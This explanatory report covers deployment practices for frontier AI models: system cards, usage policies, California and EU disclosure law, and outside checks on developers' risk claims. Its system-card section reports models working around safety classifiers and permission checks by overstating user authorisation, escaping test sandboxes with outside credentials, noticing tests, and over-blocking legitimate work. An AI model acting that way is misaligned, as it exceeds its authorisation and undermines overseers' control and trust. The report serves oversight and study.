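# Deployment practices for frontier AI models: model cards, acceptable use policies, misuse escalation and vulnerability disclosure

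## What happens when a frontier model is released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, the kind used in chatbots, coding assistants and automated agents. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases one, it also publishes documents about the model, sets rules for users, looks for people who break them and decides how to respond, and takes in reports of faults from outsiders. A handful of companies started these practices voluntarily. Some are now legally required in California and the European Union, with New York and Illinois to follow.

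### What counts as a frontier model, and as a release

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines frontier AI loosely, as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. That standard moves whenever someone trains a better model, so legislators chose something they could count, the computing power used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (trained on broad data, general-purpose in output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot get under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)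 reports that New York and Illinois use the same figure. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cautions that training compute has an uncertain relationship to a model's capabilities and to the risk of misuse. California's legislators allowed for this uncertainty by stating in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and by requiring the state's Department of Technology to reassess the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. For now, the law places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more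 than $500 million in annual revenue.

Release also has a legal meaning. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving an outside laboratory access mainly for testing does not count. On that wording, use by the company's own staff does not count either, although other parts of the law deal with the risks of internal use. A company can therefore be using a model well before its legal release date. The UK government noted in 2023 that a dangerous model can do harm without ever going on sale if it is leaked or stolen.

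### Who stands between the developer and the user

Several firms may stand between the company that trained a model and the person using it. For example, a student might use a homework app that a small company built on another firm's model, which makes the small company a downstream developer. It may rent access to the model through a cloud provider and never deal directly with the original developer. The owner of the app store where the student found the app also has its own terms of service.

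NIST's draft gives each party in this chain a share of the work. Cloud providers supply the hardware and help protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters adjusted in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Hosting platforms, where people find and download models, can forbid misuse in their terms and report it when they see it. App stores can do much the same for finished products. Outside evaluators and academics test models and safeguards, and users can report misuse or faults to anyone in the chain.

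The original developer knows most about how the model works and controls how it first reaches other people, but knows much less about where it ends up. The downstream developer chooses the setting and audience and adds or leaves out safeguards, and its product may inherit the underlying model's risks. NIST therefore wants original developers to tell the companies that build on their models which precautions to take, and to ask the channels that distribute a model to watch for misuse and share information about that monitoring. If a homework app did no monitoring of its own, the original developer would have only the requests themselves to judge whether a student or someone else was typing.

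### Forms of release

How much control the developer keeps depends mostly on who ends up holding the weights.

The developer or a cloud provider keeps the weights of a hosted model, and users send requests to a server through a website or an API (an interface that lets one program call another). *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, notes that the provider can restrict access and monitor use because nobody outside takes possession of the model. The provider can block a request, limit an account, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model. But this control has gaps, because many customers want to fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own data), and NIST points out that customers who do so can weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

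A developer can also release a model to a restricted group first and widen access in stages. In NIST's example, cybersecurity professionals get the model first and use it to fix bugs before everyone else has access. A developer can also offer a model through an API, see how people use it, and publish the weights later. Both approaches provide evidence from real use while the developer can still decide against widening access. The quality of that evidence depends on who the early users are. A few hundred vetted professionals will show whether the model is useful to defenders, but they will probably not behave like the attackers who gain access after a general release.

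An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run on their own machines, copy and alter. By releasing the weights, the developer permanently gives up most of its control over the model. It has no server logs to read or accounts to ban for copies that others run. NIST notes that once the weights have spread, the options for rolling the model back or stopping further sharing are "severely limited". The Partnership on AI adds that the original developer effectively cannot shut down the systems that other people build from them. Some open-weight models are also available through an API, but the API's operator sees only the traffic on its own servers.

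The developer of an open-weight model has to do most of the protective work before release. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or use training methods that make safeguards harder to remove. It can have testers try to remove the safety features by further training, as a hostile user would, and it can attach a licence that prohibits harmful applications. After release, it can check public forums and code repositories for signs of misuse and ask hosting platforms to deal with altered copies distributed for misuse. For specialised open models, the Partnership on AI recommends little more than this light monitoring.

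NIST tells developers to assess a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of tools people already have. On that reasoning, an open release adds little risk if an equally capable model is already free to download, but may add much more if the model is the first with its capabilities. Marginal risk is hard to estimate in advance, however, and attackers keep learning how to misuse a model after its release. NIST therefore says developers should consider leaving a margin of safety between the risk they estimate before release and the risk they anticipate in the real world, with a larger margin where the harm would be severe or the estimate is uncertain. This advice matters most for open weights, because a developer cannot withdraw them if its estimate turns out to be wrong.

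### How developers decide which safeguards a release needs

Many large developers have set out in advance, in a published policy called a safety framework, which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires. The developer starts from a route to severe harm, such as a novice making a biological weapon, and names the capability that would open that route. It then tests the model and, if the model has reached the threshold, holds it back until the matching safeguards are in place. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model counts as "High" in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical", the safeguards must be in place during development. In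 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR identified twelve companies with such policies. All twelve policies covered safeguards at deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and only nine gave conditions for halting a deployment. The UK government wanted thresholds so concrete that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them, but it doubted that any fixed set of tests could reliably catch every risk. The company that wants to release the model therefore has to rely a good deal on its own judgement in deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold.

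### The five practices

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is the most obvious safeguard, but it is not enough. NIST observed in January 2025 that models often comply once someone rewords the request or adds text to it. Developers therefore put other measures around the model, and each of the five practices addresses a different question.

When a developer releases a frontier model, it publishes a model card or a system card. A model card is a structured document that covers the model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer and also describes the safeguards and the developer's findings about risk. An acceptable use policy sets binding rules for how individual users and companies that build on the model may use it.

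Once a hosted model is released, the first check for rule violations usually falls to classifiers, automated systems that label a request, an answer or an account as a likely violation. NIST suggests that people review what the cheaper automated scan flags, partly to save money and partly so that people read fewer private conversations. The developer can then block a single answer, limit an account or ban it. It can also escalate the case, which means passing it to people with more expertise or authority, sometimes the police.

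Outside researchers who find a way around a model's safeguards have done more or less what the usage rules forbid and what the classifiers are meant to detect, so a developer that wants to hear about these faults has to make reporting safe. It can publish a disclosure policy that explains where to send a report and how the company will respond, pay a bounty for useful finds, and offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith under the stated rules.

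### Where the practices came from

In June 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, issued a joint statement on responsible deployment. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) recommends publishing usage guidelines, enforcing them, documenting known weaknesses and sharing lessons about misuse. The misuse it names is spam, fraud and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns), whereas later safety frameworks cover weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supported the statement. The three companies drew on their experience with APIs and hoped the principles would also be useful for open releases, but several of the enforcement tools they listed, such as rate limits and monitoring for unusual activity, need a server between the user and the model. The statement also includes no way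 for outsiders to report faults.

The Partnership on AI's guidance lets a developer pick a type of model and a type of release, then gives recommended practices for that combination. The UK government published its paper on 27 October 2023, days before it hosted an international AI safety summit. The paper described nine processes but did not make any of them policy. Many leading companies had already committed to six of the nine that July, including public reporting on models and a channel for vulnerability reports. The UK government added monitoring for misuse to those six, although the 2022 statement had already recommended it.

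NIST's draft, AI 800-1, is the most detailed of the four documents. NIST issued the first version in July 2024, received comments from more than 70 experts, and published a second in January 2025 with new material on open models and the supply chain, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The draft is voluntary and has seven objectives, which run from identifying possible misuse before training to public disclosure after release. It also covers disclosure policies, safe harbours and bounties. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST has since turned to incident response, and its AI centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI.

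California wrote parts of this into law with SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Frontier developers must publish a document with each new model and report critical safety incidents, and the large ones must also publish a safety framework. Developers still decide whom to ban and whether to offer researchers a safe harbour. The EU has its own documentation and incident duties. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, though most of the Illinois duties start a year later, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, only a non-binding accord from September 2026 between the White House and the leaders of six companies, as CBS News reported in *With new Democratic Congress incoming,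 Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

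## Model cards and system cards: what they contain and how they are made

The model card began as a one- or two-page form for much simpler systems. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) had in mind mainly models that do one job, such as spotting smiles in photographs or abuse in online comments. Developers released such models with little information about how often they failed, or on whom, and the failures emerged only once people were using the products. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that these systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women.

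Mitchell and colleagues proposed a card with nine fields:

- Model details: who built the model, when, which version and type it is, its licence, and where to send questions.
- Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses it rules out.
- Factors: the groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: how the developer measured performance and where it set any decision thresholds.
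- Evaluation data: the datasets behind the results, and why the developer chose them.
- Training data: the same information about the training set, where the developer can share it.
- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor alone and for factors in combination.
- Ethical considerations.
- Caveats and recommendations.

The main purpose of the model card format was to break down results by group. A face detector that finds 95% of the faces in a test set might find 99% of those from a group that makes up nine-tenths of the set, but only 59% of the rest. The overall figure would not show this gap. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of factors, because a model can perform acceptably on average for women and for dark-skinned people but still fail dark-skinned women.

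"Model Cards for Model Reporting" was meant to help buyers compare models and to help people harmed by a model seek a remedy. But it was not meant to force companies to reveal proprietary training methods, and it allowed for developers who could share very little about training data. Developers of frontier models have used that exception to disclose as little as possible about theirs.

### From model card to system card

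Several of the nine fields fit a frontier model badly. The intended use of a general assistant is almost anything its usage policy allows, and no short list of factors covers everyone who might talk to it. What a user gets also depends on safeguards and access rules, which a document about the weights alone would leave out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's classifiers block a request in either area, an older Claude model answers instead.

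Safety frameworks gave developers another reason to write longer cards, because a company that has published a framework needs somewhere to show that it has followed it. OpenAI describes its system card for GPT-5.6 as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the model's safety risks before deployment.

Meanwhile, developers disclosed fewer technical details. When OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a 2025 commentary, blames competitive pressure for turning cards from something like a nutrition label into reports on safety testing. Competition is a good explanation for the missing details, but the safety frameworks are a likelier reason that companies volunteer hundreds of pages about their own models' bad behaviour.

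The longer documents are harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes nearly thirty pages to "monitorability", which is roughly whether someone reading the model's written reasoning could catch it misbehaving. Anthropic spends about as many pages on model welfare, the question of whether the model has interests that deserve consideration. It also organizes its material differently, so the two can't be compared field by field. Anthropic (2026) also publishes short summary tables for its models on its Transparency Hub website, which are closer in length to what Mitchell and colleagues had in mind.

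### A current card, part by part

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, whose card follows much the same outline.

Anthropic describes the training data in less than a page. It says the data came from public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, and that it removed duplicates and filtered the data. It also says its web crawler follows site owners' instructions and does not access password-protected pages. The description tells website owners how to keep the crawler away and customers that the model's knowledge stops in June 2026. But it gives no quantities and names no datasets, so a researcher could not use it to check, for example, whether benchmark answers had leaked into the training data. Mowshowitz (2026), in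 *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, one of a long series of reviews of these cards, found no meaningful change in this part from earlier editions.

Capability tests take up far more space, with forty pages of scores in coding, office work, medicine and other fields that help customers decide what to use the model for. Separate tests check for dangerous capabilities, and the results determine which safeguards Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires. In chemistry and biology, a model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was past CB-1 and short of CB-2.

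The passages Mowshowitz quotes from the 5.2 card show the evidence behind such a judgement. Participants worked with Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic decided that the results fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision. This is a fair question because no formula connects the scores to the threshold.

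Results in cybersecurity are easier to interpret. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities to see how many it could find on its own. Help Net Security reports that it found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. Security teams can take that as a rough guide to what the model could do for them, or for an attacker who got hold of it.

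The misuse tests examine how the model responds to requests for harmful help. Testers send single harmful requests and hold longer conversations, and they also send harmless requests on sensitive subjects to see whether the model refuses too often. In other tests, they give the model tools and ask it to write malicious code or run an influence campaign. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave bad answers to single harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own site, where a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the conversation) includes safety instructions. This matters to downstream developers because a product they build through the API will not have those instructions unless they write their own.

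Some test results don't support a conclusion. In the influence campaign test, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to tell models apart, and the model was trying to influence simulated people.

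Alignment tests check for harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, such as deceiving a user or getting round a restriction to finish a task. They take up the longest part of the card, at 49 pages. Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour, reviewed its conduct in training, examined its internal workings and monitored its use by the company's own staff. During internal use, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic found that the model was trying to complete the user's task, with no sign of a separate goal. Even so, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents it had recently disclosed from its cybersecurity tests.

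These pages are useful to a company deciding how much freedom to give an AI agent. To test version 5.2, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment that should keep a program away from everything else). The model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement if it carries over to real work. However, both 5.2 products flagged their situation as a possible test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

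The part on safeguards covers which requests the classifiers should block and how well they withstand attacks by internal and external testers. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that defeats its safeguards) for Fable 5.1. It also acknowledged choosing a wide safety margin, which meant the classifiers would still block some legitimate work. Anyone planning a security or biology product can use this part to see which tasks will need trusted access, though the answer changes quickly. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it described the newer safeguards as equally robust.

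Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It also gave outside evaluators versions of the model with and without harmlessness training, and used their findings in its launch decision. One of these evaluators found Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The outside evaluators for version 5.2 were METR, the company Frontier Design and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

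Outside testers do not always agree with the developer. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own biology tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. OpenAI included all three sets of results in its card, so researchers and officials can see the disagreement.

When deciding on a release, the company compares its findings with its framework. Anthropic used its finding on biology to justify releasing Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 and keeping the more permissive Mythos for vetted users. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above "High". It rated both "High" in biology and chemistry, and Astra was its first externally released model to reach "High" in AI self-improvement. OpenAI applied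 what it called its strongest safeguards yet, and planned to offer fewer cybersecurity refusals at launch only to a small, separately approved group. A regulator can compare such ratings with the company's published promises, but neither California nor the EU requires an official to approve the release.

### How developers produce a card

Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and a result from an early snapshot may not hold for the finished model. Anthropic's rule is to report results from the final snapshots unless the card states otherwise. Outside testers may get an earlier snapshot, and Mowshowitz points out that METR did with version 5.2.

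Whether the safeguards were on matters just as much. Testers use a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, to find out what an attacker could do after defeating them, and they test Fable to see what ordinary users will experience. It is less clear what safeguards Mythos 5.1 has, because Anthropic describes it as having none in the card's section on test methods but more permissive ones in the summary. Anthropic labels each result with the configuration it tested, and a reader comparing two numbers needs to check those labels first.

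Anthropic uses crowd workers hired through outside platforms, as well as its own staff, for some safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The 5.1 card has a section in which Claude reviews the alignment assessment.

The card comes out with the model, and work on it seems to continue right up to the launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April. The next day the company removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model, and corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared on 9 June, and two days later the company fixed several charts that named the wrong product. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI softened a passage about AI self-improvement on the day it launched GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System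 Card* (2026) opens with a change log, as many Anthropic cards do. Because a card's text can still change after testing ends with the final snapshot, anyone quoting a card should note which version they used.

Developers sometimes cover a new model in an addendum to an existing card instead of writing a full one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, reports results under many of the same headings as the original card, published less than two months earlier.

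### What California requires

California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that deals with published documents, requires a transparency report before or at the moment of deployment. The duty covers new frontier models and substantially modified versions of existing ones. As Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* stresses, it binds every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue line. The minimum contents are short:

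- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

The list includes no test results. A smaller frontier developer could comply with a single page containing less information than the 2018 model card called for. Some sentences in Anthropic's introduction correspond to items on the list, such as the one stating that Claude outputs only text and the one directing readers to a support page.

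Large frontier developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model escaping control. The pages on mental health, bias and factual errors in current cards are therefore mostly voluntary.

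A developer can put all this in a system card instead of a separate report. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services nonpublic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

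The law firm ZwillGen warned that companies might have to update existing model cards to include the detail SB 53 requires, and that misleading statements could now bring civil liability. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This liability may affect how companies write model cards more than the detail requirement does, because it gives their lawyers a reason to read the risk sections closely. That may make those sections more accurate and will probably make them more guarded.

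### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act relies much more on documents that the public never sees. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for both the Code and SB 53.

Signatories fill in a Model Documentation Form for each model. It covers the model's identity and release dates, architecture, size, inputs and outputs, licence, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. The form marks each item for up to three recipients. Downstream developers get the information they need to build on the model and meet their own legal duties, including the formats it accepts, how to integrate it and the types of data it was trained on. Signatories must make this information available unprompted, and normally have 14 days to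 answer requests for more. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask for the rest, including the amount of computing power used in training and the reasons for the main design choices. National authorities can obtain information through the AI Office when they need it for their own supervision, for example of a high-risk product built on someone else's model. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of the form but does not require it.

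For the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, signatories also write a Safety and Security Model Report. It resembles a system card, but is written for officials who are entitled to see confidential information. The developer describes the model and its expected uses, documents the risk assessment and safeguards, and attaches available reports from outside evaluators. The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, with what margin of safety, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can look at the model's answers as well as its scores.

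The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version first. Signatories publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| Item | Who receives it | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions | Public | SB 53 |
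| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' role | Public (large developers only) | SB 53 |
| Summary of the content used for training | Public | EU AI Act |
| Integration instructions, input formats, types and origin of training data | Downstream developers; EU officials on request | EU AI Act and Code |
| Training compute, energy use and design choices | EU officials only, on request | EU AI Act and Code |
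| Full Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office only | EU Code |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | California Office of Emergency Services only | SB 53 |

### Which duties officials can enforce today

California's attorney general has been able to enforce SB 53 since January 2026, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the law itself sets no fine if they fail to.

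In the EU, the documentation duties have applied to newly released general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission enforces the Act, so a company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did, does not have to use the Model Documentation Form or write a report under the Code's headings. It must still show by other adequate means that it meets the same legal obligations. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

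## How far system cards can be relied on

The threat of a fine does little to help a reader decide today whether to believe a system card. The developer may have published the card late or not at all, left something out, misjudged the model, or described safeguards that were not working. Anyone can notice a missing card, and a reader with a checklist can find missing topics. Misjudgements and broken safeguards are much harder to detect from outside because the evidence of them usually stays inside the company.

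### Late and missing cards

In two well-known cases from spring 2025, companies set aside their usual practice for model and system cards by choosing what to call a release. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in late March as an experimental release and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and said that none was coming because it did not consider the model a frontier model.

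California's SB 53 has since made that harder, because its definitions apply whatever the developer calls the release. Anthropic and OpenAI also published cards alongside their main releases of 2026, so their timing has improved.

Developers write system cards for releases, so a model used only by the company's own staff doesn't get one. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026, and that its researchers were using such models to speed up their own work. Anthropic partly fills this gap with periodic risk reports, which cover internal models as well as public ones. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses Model 2 alongside the released Mythos 5, but Models 3 and 4 came too late to be included.

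### What developers leave out

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, tried to measure what model cards leave out. They sorted the contents of 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share downloadable models, into eleven categories. They then marked each category as detailed, merely mentioned or absent in each card.

More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias or the uses the developer had ruled out. Only about 20% dealt with interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. According to a caption in the paper, safety-critical categories are "often" below 50%, but among the rates given in the text, only interpretability's is that low. The bigger problem was that many of the cards that mentioned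 safety testing or bias did so superficially. Developers also used so many different headings (97 for information about usage alone) that comparing cards automatically would be very difficult.

Most models on Hugging Face are not frontier models, so these percentages are weak evidence about the 200-page cards from the largest companies. Mamirov and colleagues also used an automated system to score 50 models from large and small developers. The system searched the web for documentation on each topic, and three language models voted on how complete it was. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored around 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. Documentation on deception scored worst, losing 148 of a possible 200 points.

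The automated scores should be read with some caution, because a topic could count as absent if the search missed a document. The paper also describes a framework of 23 items, but its table lists 36. Neither exercise tested whether the claims in the documents were true.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their main model, what they disclose about its abilities and risks, and what they reveal about its use after release. The index draws on information that developers supply, which Mamirov and colleagues think adds depth but reduces independence. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall does not mean that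 every developer became more secretive, but it gives little support to the idea that disclosure improves by itself as the industry matures.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practice as a whole. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur of the advocacy group Encode, then graded each company in six domains covering 37 indicators. Each expert chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

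Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three did better on information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+ and the other two got a B-minus, than on risk assessment, where each got a C+. Anthropic's B+ does not measure its system cards alone, because the information-sharing domain also covers voluntary commitments, including whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

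xAI's results vary widely depending on what each study measures. The company received about 80% for completeness of documentation in one study, 14 out of 100 for transparency in another and an F for safety practice in a third. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. A company can write something under every expected heading without having such a procedure, so a high completeness score is weak evidence that a model is safe to use.

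### When the developer misjudges the model

Within a single system card, the results of OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6.2 conflicted with those of its outside testers. The most thorough outside checks, however, have been of Anthropic's risk reports. These reports rest on much the same kind of judgement as the risk sections of a system card, so their mistakes suggest how a card could go wrong.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and agreed with the conclusion, but did not think Anthropic had supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but its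 own tests of the model persuaded it, along with the lack of any public sign after release that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field.

The August report raised a more serious problem. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR was allowed to read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

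The public wording was literally compatible with a figure of 1.97, but it would have led readers to think, wrongly, that Anthropic was confident the figure was below two. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

Anthropic's safety framework ties some of its obligations to how fast AI is speeding up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future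 models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

METR could make this check only because Anthropic gave it internal information. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and records of training efficiency, computing power and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 staff. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of this access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, along with its acknowledgement that Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it checked Anthropic's records and interpretation without repeating its tests.

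METR's own estimate is far from certain. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. In its main analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa notes, other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may therefore have been right that the figure was below two, but METR's criticism of how the company presented its uncertainty would still stand.

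### Safeguards that were not in place

In August, Anthropic disclosed another problem. It had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, the company raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though the new rating was still no higher than "low".

The classifier results in a system card date from before launch, so they don't show whether the company is still running the classifiers months later on all the traffic they are supposed to cover. A company that wrote a card during the gap in coverage could have described the classifiers in good faith and still given readers too much confidence. SB 53's good-faith exception would probably cover such a mistake.

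Outsiders can test whether a public product blocks dangerous requests, but they would struggle to find a gap that affects only some traffic or only the monitoring behind the scenes. In this case they depended on Anthropic to disclose the gap. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming things that it didn't have to, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst. Critics of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex release alleged a more deliberate failure, saying that the company had skipped safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied this.

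### Why companies redact, and what it costs

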